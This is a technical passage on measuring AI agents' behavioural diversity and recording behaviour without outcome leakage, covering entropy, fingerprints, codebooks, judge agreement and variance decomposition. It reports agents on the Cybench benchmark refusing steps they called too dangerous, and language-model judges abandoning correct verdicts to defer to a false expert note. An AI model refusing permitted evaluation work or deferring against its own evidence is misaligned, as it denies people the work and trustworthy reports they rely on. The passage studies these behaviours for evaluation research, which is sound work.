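Entropy does not depend on how different the strategies are. If the two most common ones were nearly alike, with a distance of 0.2, the mean pairwise distance for the 5, 3, 2 split would drop from 0.69 to 0.42, but the entropy would stay at 1.03. The Vendi Score, which *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses alongside coverage, is an effective number that accounts for similarity. It is calculated from a table of how similar each pair of behaviours is, without a grid or grouping. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, after the table is divided by the number of runs. If runs of the same strategy are identical and different strategies have zero similarity, the score for this split is again 2.8. If the two most common strategies have a similarity of 0.8,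 it falls to 2.1.

The participation ratio answers another question: in how many independent ways do the runs differ? It requires each behaviour record to be a list of numbers. The eigenvalues λ of the records' covariance matrix give the variance along each independent direction, and

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If runs vary along three directions, with variances in the proportions 5, 3 and 2, their participation ratio is 100/38, or about 2.6. Runs that differ only in how often they test have a ratio of 1, however widely that frequency varies. Doubling every difference between runs would double the mean pairwise distance but leave the ratio unchanged.

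### Diversity within a team

The same tools can compare the members of a team instead of repeated runs of one agent. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) developed *System Neural Diversity* for teams of simulated robots that learn together. They measure the behavioural distance between two robots by giving both the same observations and comparing their action probabilities. System Neural Diversity is the average of this distance over all pairs in the team.

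In one experiment, four robots had to reach goals in a flat space. Teams earned the same reward whether each robot had its own goal, some robots shared a goal or all four shared one. System Neural Diversity was about 1.4 when each robot had its own goal and below 0.1 when all four shared one.

Bettini and colleagues compared their measure, System Neural Diversity, which is the average distance between pairs of robots, with an older one based on entropy. When they increased the team from two robots to eight, each with its own goal, the older measure rose from 1.51 to 5.21, while System Neural Diversity stayed between 1.42 and 1.51. When they divided each team evenly between two goals, System Neural Diversity fell from 1.49 to 0.81 as the team grew, because a larger share of pairs were near copies. Entropy is more useful for judging how many different skills a team has, and System Neural Diversity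 for judging how different two typical members are.

### Comparing equal numbers of runs

The number of strategies seen can only rise with more runs. An agent that uses three strategies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time will show an average of 2.0 of them in three runs and 2.9 in ten. Entropy has a milder form of the same problem. With ten runs, the estimate for this agent is about 0.1 nats too low on average. Mean pairwise distance does not have this bias, although it is less precise with few runs.

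Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this growth in *Beyond Accuracy*, where they asked four language models to solve competition mathematics problems in several different ways. On a subset of 20 problems, they gave each model the same request three times. The total number of distinct valid strategies, counted separately for each model, rose from 144 to 167, then 177.

Unequal sampling also complicates the paper's main result. When asked for one solution to each of 80 problems, all four models answered 95% to 100% correctly. When asked for several, they each found between 110 and 184 strategies, compared with 217 in solutions from an online community. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the number of strategies. But the community's total comes from many people, while each model answered only once per problem. Together, the four models found 225 strategies, 175 of which were among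 the community's 217. Even after three attempts on the 20 problems, though, the best single model had found 39 of the 55 human strategies.

The usual remedy is rarefaction, which reduces the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. Suppose one agent has ten runs, split 5, 3 and 2 across three strategies, and another has five runs. The evaluator repeatedly draws five of the ten runs at random and counts the strategies in each draw. The average count, 2.7, can be compared fairly with the other agent's count.

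*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) uses this technique to compare two ways of training a model for mathematics. Each method produced 32 answers per problem. The comparison covers the 441 of 500 problems on which both methods had at least eight correct answers, and averages over 10,000 random draws of eight correct answers from each. Drawing the same number from each method prevents the more accurate one from looking more varied just because it has more correct answers. But the result describes only the variety among correct answers to problems that both methods can solve.

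### Behavioural fingerprints in collective games

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, applied several of these measures to language models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games in which private and common interests conflict. In the public goods game, for example, each player keeps a unit of money or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all players. The models described each strategy, a complete plan for playing, in words and then turned it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude and half for a selfish one. The study collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

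To record a strategy's behaviour, Willis and colleagues ran its program on every history it could face in seven rounds with three opponents. A player learns only how many opponents cooperated in the last round, from none to three, so each round has four possible results. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 possible histories. They ran the program 30 times on each history, because some programs choose at random, and recorded how often it cooperated. The resulting list of 5,461 cooperation rates is the strategy's behavioural fingerprint, calculated without using payoffs.

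The table gives the results for the public goods game. Willis and colleagues scaled the mean pairwise distance so that lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a distance of 1.

| Model and attitude | Cooperation rate | Mean pairwise distance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 68% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Claude, selfish | 8% | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemini, collective | 39% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
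| Gemini, selfish | 14% | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT, collective | 67% | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 0.8 | 4.0 |

For two programs that never choose at random, a distance of 1.3 means they act differently after about 28% of histories, and a distance of 0.6 means about 6%. Gemini's selfish strategies were therefore the most alike of the six groups, yet they had the highest participation ratio, meaning that their small differences were more independent of one another than those in the other groups. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the participation ratio was lower for every model and attitude. Willis and colleagues suggest that the strategies in that game mostly reacted to how much of the resource was left rather than to the other players.

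They measured results separately by having the strategies play each other. In the public goods game, groups made up only of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, while GPT's selfish groups earned close to the minimum possible. The fingerprints barely showed this difference, with average cooperation rates of 14% for Gemini and 9% for GPT. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated much more than the others in every round except the last. But 4,096 of the 5,461 histories, or 75%, lead up to the last round, so the average mostly reflects that round.

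### Who chooses the axes

Giving every history the same weight in the fingerprint was a choice, and it hid an important difference, even though the fingerprint looks exhaustive. The general objection is that a map reflects the interests of whoever chose its axes. In the example of 50 coding runs, an evaluator who recorded only the number of files read would find that the agent succeeded in 25% of runs when it read one or two files and 79% when it read three to nine, and would naturally advise making it read more. Recording test use as well shows that when the agent read only one or two files, it succeeded half the time if it also ran the tests and once in twelve if it did not.

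Descriptors that are easy to measure can also leave out much of what an agent does. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses MAP-Elites to create agents for a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Each agent is placed by how often it gives a hint when it can and how much it knows about the cards it plays. An earlier version used the risk an agent took as a descriptor, but the researchers replaced it because a partner could not estimate it during play. They acknowledge that the descriptors do not determine which hint an agent gives. Two agents in the same cell may therefore use hints to mean different things.

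*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) collected strategies from four Chinese models for a repeated two-player game, sorted them into ten intervals by how often they cooperated, and used entropy to measure how widely they were spread. With one kind of prompt, entropy was 0 for Qwen3-Max, because all 25 strategies for each attitude had the same cooperation rate. The highest figure, 1.69 nats for GLM-5.1, corresponds to about 5.4 equally common intervals. But the measure considers only cooperation rate, so it would count a strategy that copies its opponent and one that alternates regardless of its opponent's moves as the same if both cooperated half the time.

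Letting an algorithm form the groups removes only some of the researchers' choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on 760 trajectories of people and seven language models playing a game about a race to develop AI. The algorithm grouped the trajectories without preset strategies, but it used 15 features that the researchers had selected. The resulting map was still informative. People were near the middle on average, but individuals were spread over regions that several different models occupied. A model can therefore match the human average without showing anything like the human range. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) goes further with a search that learns its own descriptors, but its evaluation still measures coverage on a grid that people designed.

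Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) use no hand-picked descriptors in *Agent Behavior Maps*. They took 500 recorded trajectories from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and calculated how likely each of 100 models would be to take each of the 10,388 recorded actions. They then subtracted each model's average from its figures and used the results as its position on the map. On new ALFWorld tasks, models close together on the map took more similar sequences of actions than models with similar success rates did. The link between map position and behaviour remained after adjusting for success rate and model size. In three other environments, the adjusted link was weak, and on some measures it vanished or reversed.

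This method requires researchers to choose trajectories instead of axes. If two models act differently only in situations that none of the 500 trajectories reaches, the map cannot separate them. The method also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to given text, which many commercial services do not provide. Because Fujikawa and colleagues checked the map against one run per task, they could not compare the distance between neighbouring models with the variation between runs of a single model.

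## How to record behaviour without letting the result colour the record

If an evaluator uses the scores when recording an agent's behaviour, a map of the agent's strategies cannot show which ones work, because part of the link between behaviour and success comes from the recording itself. For example, someone who knows that a run failed may call a long search aimless, but call the same search thorough if the run passed. This risk is greater for records that require more judgement.

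### Four records of one run

Here is one complete run of the earlier invented task, the date function that crashes on empty input:

1. The agent writes that it will look for the function, and searches the code for its name.
2. It reads the file and notes that nothing checks for empty input.
3. It adds a check.
4. It runs the tests, and one fails.
5. It works out that other code expects an error here, and changes the check.
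6. It runs the tests again, and they all pass.
7. It submits the patch with the message "Fixed, all tests pass".

| Kind of record | Record of this run | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of actions | 1 search, 1 read, 2 edits, 2 test runs, 1 submission | How much the agent did of each thing | Order and reasons |
| Labelled sequence | search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit | Order, including the return to the code after a test | The content of each action |
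| Text embedding | A long list of numbers | Overall resemblance to other runs | Which features make two runs alike |
| Answers to a rubric | Tested before submitting: yes. Changed approach after a failure: yes | The properties the evaluator asked about | Everything else |

A program can count actions from the log. Dubois and colleagues suggest that one careful person is enough to check such objective features. But counts leave out the order of actions, so an agent that ran the tests twice before editing the code would have the same counts as this one.

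A program can also label actions by the tool the agent used, but a person or a model has to label the thinking in steps 2 and 5. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides Act-ONOMY, a codebook (a list of labels with definitions). It has 10 actions, such as planning, retrieval and evaluating, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The paper's software attaches each label to a quotation from the log so that a reader can check it. In one run, counts of commands would show only that the agent submitted without a test. Four labels in a row also show that it concluded its changes were in place, noted that it should test them, and recognised that it couldn't run a Django server before submitting anyway.

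An embedding model turns text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. AgentDiagnose, a toolkit by Ou, Guo and colleagues (2025), embeds verb-noun pairs from agents' reasoning and places "set project" near "create project" and "fork project". Researchers can also train embeddings of whole runs to predict outcomes, as *Divergent Paths* (2026) does. Two runs may have similar embeddings only because their tasks concern the same subject, or because both end with "all tests pass". Embeddings provide no labels to compare with a person's, but an evaluator can check for this problem by asking people whether runs with similar embeddings look alike to them.

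Rubric answers are the easiest to read but need the most judgement. Deciding whether the agent explored sensibly takes more judgement than deciding whether it tested its patch, which is close to a matter of fact.

### How well labels agree with people

Evaluators usually check labels by asking a person to label some of the same material. Two labellers will sometimes agree by chance, so a common measure is Cohen's kappa. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

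$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Gao and colleagues fixed their codebook and then had two authors label 20 sentences that neither had seen. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. Kappa between a language model and the main human coder was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for sub-actions.

Those sentences came from research papers, which describe behaviour more tidily than an agent's log does. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-120B label logs using the same codebook, then compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight runs. Agreement across all ten actions was low, with a kappa of only 0.30.

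Kappa for individual actions is mostly lower than the pooled figure. The person found "executing" in 41 steps and the model found it in 34, with a kappa of 0.25. This implies that they agreed on about 37 of the 56 steps, or 66%, when chance would give 55%. For planning, kappa was 0.22, and the model found it in twice as many steps as the person. For evaluating and reflecting, kappa was slightly below zero. The average kappa over the nine actions that occurred is about 0.13. The pooled figure is higher because it also counts agreement that "executing" is common and "learning" is absent. All these estimates are rough because they come from one annotator and eight runs.

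Rubric scores have a similar problem. Ou and colleagues gave a model and human annotators the same 30 web-browsing runs and the same scoring criteria. Their scores correlated at 0.78 for how well the agent broke a task into parts, but only 0.39 for how well it backtracked and explored. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automatic judgements consistently agreed with people less about process than about outcomes. Random errors in a behaviour record make any real link with success look weaker, but errors that depend on the outcome are worse because they can create the appearance of a link where there is none.

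Labels can also be checked without annotators, by planting known faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, wrote a program that handles customer-service requests correctly, then changed one step per run to produce 300 faulty runs alongside 100 clean ones. Each judge is rated by the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of their clean originals it flags. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged every clean run. A larger model told to check each step caught all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged, with no false alarms. It was much worse at catching promises that Mohammadi had added to the reply. It always flagged one of the four invented sentences, but caught only one of the 42 faults that used the other three. Scripted runs with a single planted fault are simpler than real runs, so these detection rates may not carry over.

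### Seven steps from a question to a result

The guide by Dubois and colleagues sets out a procedure for analysing logs. Their example began with surprisingly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges.

1. Define the purpose. They wanted to know whether something had made the evaluation's results invalid.
2. Prepare a database. They removed incomplete runs and gave models and scores standard names, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
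3. Explore the logs by reading some of them. Several agents had declined to take steps they described as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" found some of these refusals but missed others.
4. Refine the question until it names something observable. "Why did the agent fail?" became a question about whether it refused.
5. Develop a scanner, which is any automatic method of detecting a pattern. They gave a language model definitions of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. They advise asking the model to explain its answer before giving a label, and to cite the relevant passages.
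6. Validate the scanner against human labels. The sample should include every category, uncertain cases and runs in which the scanner found nothing, since otherwise its misses stay hidden. Raters should know neither the scanner's answers nor what the researcher hopes to find. Subjective labels need several raters.
7. Use the results, for example by rerunning the tasks that agents refused or testing whether refusals predict failure.

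In the example, the scanner chose the correct label out of four in 99.0% of cases. One researcher supplied all the human labels, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. After seeing the results, Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that give up and declare a task unsolvable, then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. This test shows whether the revision fixed the cases that prompted it, but a fresh sample is needed to measure how well it works on others. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the model behind the scanner changes.

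Steps 2 and 5 are much easier when all the logs have the same format. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) converts each run into a series of thoughts, actions and results, but this took a separate parser for each of three agents. One agent's logs were so loosely structured that its parser relied on rules of thumb. Kirgis and colleagues call for standard formats partly for this reason. With a common format, one scanner can read runs from many harnesses, and researchers can compare the same model across them. If the score has its own field, a program can also remove it from every file before anyone reads the rest.

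### The A-B-D study

Zhao and colleagues used logs in a common format to study whether a model has lasting habits that appear across tasks and harnesses. Their method is called A-B-D, for Agent Behavioral-Data.

They collected 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks and converted them to the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, in which a step is one call to the model and what came back. Removing runs that were very short, incomplete, from unsuitable models or otherwise unusable left 213,796. They then kept only models with enough runs in at least two task types, which left 179,747. Finally, they sampled up to 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness, which gave 27,803 runs across 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 task types. The final set excludes runs with several agents or branching paths, so the results don't apply to those.

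Zhao and colleagues calculated 318 features for each run. GPT-OSS-120B labelled 947,383 steps with the ten Act-ONOMY actions. The researchers used those labels to calculate 211 features, which measure how often each action occurs, which actions share a step, which action follows which, and whether an action comes early or late. The other 107 come from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in grammatical and psychological categories. The researchers removed code, file paths and similar material before using it.

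Some models appear more often with certain tasks or harnesses, so a raw average would mix the model's habits with its circumstances. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues fitted

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e_i$$

where y_i is the feature's value in run i, μ is a constant, and the other terms are the effects of the task type, the harness and the model, plus whatever remains. They then subtracted the task and harness effects and added back their average. If a harness raises the share of planning by 10 points, for example, every run in that harness loses 10 points. The model term has to be in the equation because a harness used mostly with one model would otherwise absorb that model's habits. Zhao and colleagues also dropped harnesses that had run only one model, since nothing could separate the two effects.

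This adjustment treats all software engineering tasks as one type, so it does not correct for differences in difficulty within a type. It also assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount, although an instruction to plan may change one model's behaviour more than another's.

Each feature then had to pass three tests.

| Test | Question | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
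| Split-half stability | Do two random halves of a model's runs on one type of task give similar averages? | 0.7 | 179 |
| Cross-task consistency | Do models that rank high on one type of task rank high on others? | 0.3 | 118 |
| ICC | What share of the remaining variance lies between models? | 0.10 | 79 |

For split-half stability, the researchers divided the runs for each pairing of model and task type into two random halves. They averaged the feature in each half and found the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Half the runs give a noisier average than all of them, so they corrected the result to

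$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and averaged it over ten random splits. A correlation of 0.54 between halves is just enough to reach the threshold of 0.7. For cross-task consistency, they calculated the correlation between models' averages on every pair of task types with at least four models in common, then averaged these correlations. The threshold of 0.3 reflects research on people, whose behaviour in one situation seldom has a higher correlation with their behaviour in another.

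An ICC of 0.10 is a low threshold, since it means that 90% of the variance left after the adjustment is between runs of the same model. Even for the share of labels that are planning, the ICC was only 0.24. One run is therefore a poor guide to a model's habits, but for a feature with an ICC of 0.10, averages over 30 independent runs would have a reliability of about 0.77.

A stable measurement can also be inaccurate, because a labeller that makes the same mistake every time will produce very stable features. The planning share had a split-half stability of 0.96, although the labelling model and the human annotator barely agreed on which steps contained planning. The study is good evidence that models differ consistently in something the labeller detects, but much weaker evidence that it is what a person would call planning.

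Many of the 79 features rise and fall together, so Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions that account for the correlations. They kept a factor only if it explained more than factors from random data usually do, which left two factors from the action labels and four from the language.

| Factor | What a high score reflects | Highest model | Lowest model | Correlation with success |
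|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Says what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | 0.38 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each observation before acting | Kimi-K2.7-Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.06 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex | 0.00 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6-27B | −0.31 |
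| Energetic | Narrates its checks in the first person, with positive exclamations | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.20 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "no", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.11 |

The factors' names are broader than what the features measure. A model scores high on "responsible" by being polite and inclusive, whether or not it takes responsibility for anything. The factors are fairly robust, though. When the researchers left out each type of task in turn and repeated the whole analysis, the two action factors were almost unchanged each time. The absolutist factor was the least stable, and disappeared when they left out dialogue tasks. The factors had almost no relation to how models describe themselves in personality questionnaires. Self-reported extraversion, for example, had a correlation of 0.07 with the energetic factor.

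Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps models succeed, but a correlation of 0.38 across models doesn't establish that. Newer models score higher on planfulness, and they may succeed more often for other reasons.

### How the result gets into the record

A simple test for outcome leakage is to record the behaviour in one run twice, first with a note that the run passed and then with a note that it failed. The agent's behaviour is the same both times, so any difference between the two records is leakage.

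The log of a run may itself reveal the result. The invented agent ends with "Fixed, all tests pass", and a model that summarises or embeds the whole log will include that claim. The A-B-D language features use all the text an agent writes, so a cheerful closing message could raise the scores for positive emotion in runs that end well. Removing the final message and any grader output before coding solves this. Test results in the middle of a run are harder to deal with, because hiding the failure in step 4 would make the second edit look pointless. An evaluator can instead label each step using only what came before it. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) similarly allows the reasoning behind a label to use the question, the earlier history and the action itself, but not the action's result, the final answer or the evaluation.

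The length of a run can also reveal its result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* re-examined a set of web-browsing runs in which 707 had exceeded their step budget, and human annotators had marked 94% of those 707 as failures. Labels such as "early" and "late" depend on length, because nobody can tell that a step falls in the last third until the run is over. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence by testing predictors at points identifiable while the agent is still working.

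A judge who sees the grade is a more serious problem, and examining the evidence more closely doesn't solve it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four language models logs of agents' runs, along with tools to inspect the results, and asked whether each agent had succeeded. In some trials, they added a false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and still marked the run as a failure. When the two Claude judges changed a correct verdict, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the log changed about one correct verdict in ten.

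Brown and colleagues found a similar effect when a model describes behaviour rather than judging success. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of error types and asked which ones a failed run contained. The model marked more error types as present when a note said they were there, but the effect was much smaller when the note only asked it to check for them. Simple countermeasures reduced the bias without removing it.

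Withholding the score from a judge is therefore safer than telling the judge to ignore it. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) instructs a model to describe an agent's visible actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct. But the model also receives the reference patch and the agent's patch, so it can compare the two. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving scanners the original scores as context. This may help when the aim is to find cheating or broken tasks, but not when it is to relate behaviour to success later.

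A comparison in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the set-up matters. The researchers asked judges to mark the first mistake in coding runs. Two GPT-6 models, using a prompt from a project that annotates failures, each found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A Claude model and a human annotator saw only the task and the steps. The Claude model found no mistakes in the successful runs, and the human found a mistake in one. The judges also differed in model and prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blinding. Blinding didn't make the labels accurate either. When Shen and colleagues restarted the agent just before and just after steps the human had marked, its chance of success hadn't fallen at five of the ten steps they tested.

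People should commit to their own verdicts before seeing any others. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents on faulty tool results, had participants label 100 runs and locked their answers before showing them the automatic judge's verdicts. In 24 runs, the majority of participants had disagreed with the judge about success, mostly because the judge was stricter. After seeing its verdicts, participants accepted 84% of them. Some may have noticed their own mistakes, but others may have deferred to the judge, which can't have affected the locked answers.

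Leakage can also enter through the choice of features, even if nobody sees the score while labelling. If an evaluator tests 318 features that are unrelated to success, about 16 will appear to predict it by chance at the 5% level. A record built from those 16 will seem to show that behaviour matters. Sahoo and colleagues' quality score has a related weakness because its cutoff was tuned to outcomes. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing features using criteria that don't involve outcomes, as the three A-B-D tests do, or by choosing them on one set of tasks and reporting the association on a different set.

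Which runs are recorded may also depend on the outcome. Suppose an agent uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 90% and 10% of the time. Among its passing runs, 90% will use the better strategy, so a record of only those runs would make the agent look far more consistent than it is. Recording every run, or a sample chosen without regard to score, avoids this.

A-B-D has a milder form of this problem, because Zhao and colleagues balanced successful and failed runs where they could. If planning accounts for 30% of a model's labels when it succeeds and 10% when it fails, and it succeeds 80% of the time, its true average is 26%, but a balanced sample would give 20%. Balancing makes it easier to compare models with different success rates, but to describe typical behaviour, an evaluator has to reweight the runs to their original proportions.

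### Fixing the codebook before opening the scores

An evaluator can combine most of these remedies in one procedure:

1. Set some runs aside and use only those to write the codebook, with definitions and examples.
2. Remove scores, final messages and grader output from the other runs, give the files random names and shuffle them.
3. Label every run, and have a second person label a sample independently.
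4. Lock the labels.
5. Join the labels to the scores.

The order matters because an evaluator who already knows the scores might apply definitions inconsistently without noticing. For example, they might count rereading a file as "checking" in one run and "going in circles" in another. Ideas that come up after step 5 are still useful, but testing them requires new runs.

Gao and colleagues wrote their codebook from descriptions in research papers, so the scores of the runs they later labelled could not have influenced it. But they found the pattern of submitting without verification by comparing one successful run with one failed run. When they then checked 32 runs, it appeared in four of the 16 failures and one of the 16 successes. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the pattern's link to failure remains a hypothesis.

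### When behaviour really does predict success

A record can predict success without leakage. In the earlier example of 50 coding runs, the agent succeeded in 26 of the 34 runs in which it ran the tests, and in 2 of the 16 in which it didn't. If a program counted the test runs from the log, the score cannot have affected the count, so the association is a real finding. Running tests may help the agent succeed by showing it what to fix. An evaluator who tried to prevent leakage by discarding every feature that predicts success would lose the behaviour most worth knowing about.

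The association may still have another cause, most likely task difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the link between a coding run's length and its success reversed depending on whether the comparison held the agent or the task fixed. Long runs are partly the result of hard tasks, whatever the agent's strategy.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two Django tasks, one that an agent solves in nine runs out of ten and another that it solves in one out of ten. A predictor that uses only these failure rates has a 90% chance of ranking a random failure as riskier than a random success (counting ties as half). Within either task, it does no better than chance. In the benchmarks they studied, such a predictor reached 94.5% across tasks and 50% among runs of the same task by the same model. A behaviour record that merely reveals which task the agent was working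 on could do just as well, even if the labeller never saw a score.

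## How to tell behavioural variation from noise in scores

An evaluator with both behaviour records and scores for the same runs can work out how much of the variation in scores comes from the agent's choice of strategy and how much is outcome noise. The evaluator can get this wrong by assuming that varied scores mean varied behaviour, dismissing a real change of strategy as noise, or counting differences in wording as differences in behaviour.

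### Three confusions

Scores can be identical while behaviour varies. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of training an agent for household tasks, such as putting a spray bottle in a cabinet, with eight runs of each. All sixteen runs succeeded, so neither agent's scores had any variance. One agent took the same route every time, by way of the dresser. The other went straight to the toilet in three runs, checked the countertop first in four and went by the dresser in one. Of the 28 possible pairs of its runs, 19 took different routes, so its behavioural diversity was 0.68, compared with 0 for the first agent. Conversely, an agent that does the same thing in every run but succeeds half the time has the widest possible spread of pass-or-fail scores.

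People are most likely to dismiss a real change in behaviour as noise when the scores barely move. Suppose an agent passed five runs out of ten before an update and six out of ten afterwards, a difference that outcome noise easily explains. But suppose the agent also ran the project's tests in all ten runs before the update and in none afterwards. If the update had no effect on testing, randomly dividing the twenty runs into two groups of ten would produce a split this complete about once in 92,000 times. An evaluator who had only the scores would miss this change in how the agent works.

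Differences in wording can be a poor guide to differences in behaviour. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) studies a small language model that splits hard logic problems into easier cases, starting from a variable it chooses. A judge model sorted the written reasoning into twelve categories. When the researchers instead clustered the reasoning by its text, the clusters followed recurring vocabulary, such as "high clause" and "setting true", and did not match the twelve categories. The clusters also overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.088 (clear clusters usually score above 0.5). The model's choice of starting variable is a better guide to its behaviour. Across five runs per problem, the model chose five different starting variables on 43 of 100 problems and the same one every time on six.

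Measures of randomness in the text have a similar weakness. Token entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token, and it rises when a model chooses freely between equally good words. *The Illusion of Diversity* argues that a model can also raise it by producing many different wrong answers. The paper proposes effective entropy, which counts only correct answers:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_o r(o)\,\pi(o)\ln\pi(o)$$

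Here π(o) is the probability of output o, and r(o) is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. Effective entropy may be a good training target, but it is unsuitable as a record of behaviour because it includes the outcome. If a model divides its correct answers evenly among four solutions, its effective entropy is 0.92 when it is right 40% of the time and 1.29 when it is right 80% of the time, although its correct answers are equally varied in both cases. The paper acknowledges this and measures the variety of strategies separately.

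### Splitting the variance by strategy

Let w_s be the share of runs that use strategy s and p_s the success rate of that strategy, so the overall pass rate is p = Σ w_s p_s. For a run with score Y that used strategy s,

$$Y - p = (Y - p_s) + (p_s - p)$$

The first bracket is the run's luck within its strategy, and the second is how far the strategy is from the agent's average. Squaring the left side and averaging over runs gives the variance of the scores. Doing the same on the right gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2(Y − p_s)(p_s − p). The cross term averages to zero, because within any one strategy the second bracket is constant and the first is zero on average. This leaves the law of total variance:

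$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\sum_s w_s\,p_s(1-p_s)}_{\text{outcome noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_s w_s\,(p_s-p)^2}_{\text{between strategies}}$$

Dividing the second term by the total gives the between-strategy share. For scores other than pass or fail, the variance within each strategy replaces p_s(1 − p_s), and average scores replace success rates.

The table applies the formula to three agents that each pass half their runs. The agents with two strategies use both equally often.

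| Agent | Outcome noise | Between strategies | Total variance | Between-strategy share | Behavioural diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy, succeeding 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Two strategies, succeeding 90% and 10% of the time | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 64% | 0.5 |
| Two strategies, both succeeding 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.5 |

All three agents have the same total variance because the variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, whatever the agent did. The variance therefore adds no information beyond the pass rate. If each agent picks its strategy afresh in each run, all three also have the same chance of passing seven runs in ten, so extra runs don't help to distinguish them. The outcome consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues also depends only on p, and is 0 for all three.

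Steering the second agent to its better strategy could raise its pass rate to 90%, but steering the third would not raise its pass rate, even though its behaviour is just as varied. A between-strategy share of zero therefore doesn't mean that the agent always behaves the same way.

Researchers can also measure outcome noise directly by holding the behaviour fixed and repeating only the last step. *Divergent Paths* did this with AgentClinic, a set of simulated consultations in which an agent plays a doctor. The researchers took 200 runs per model from cases with mixed results, kept everything up to the final diagnosis, and had the model produce that last turn ten more times. The earlier steps mostly determined whether the diagnosis was right, but for weaker models, the odds of a correct diagnosis were close to even in a substantial minority of runs. This method gives a minimum estimate of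 outcome noise, because the repeats share every step before the last turn. Runs that only share a strategy differ in other ways too, so the noise within a strategy is usually larger.

### Groups that explain scores by chance

The formula uses true success rates, but an evaluator has only a sample. Observed pass rates differ between groups by luck, so the between-strategy share in a sample is too high on average. If n runs fall into K groups that have nothing to do with the outcome, the expected share is

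$$\frac{K-1}{n-1}$$

To see why, let S² be the variance of all n scores, with n − 1 in the denominator. If a group contains n_k runs chosen at random, its average score has a variance of (S²/n_k)(1 − n_k/n). Multiplying this variance by n_k and summing over the groups gives an expected between-group sum of squares of S²(K − 1). Dividing that by the total sum of squares, S²(n − 1), gives the formula. The formula holds for any group sizes and any pass rate other than 0 or 1.

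| Groups | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 47% | 18% |

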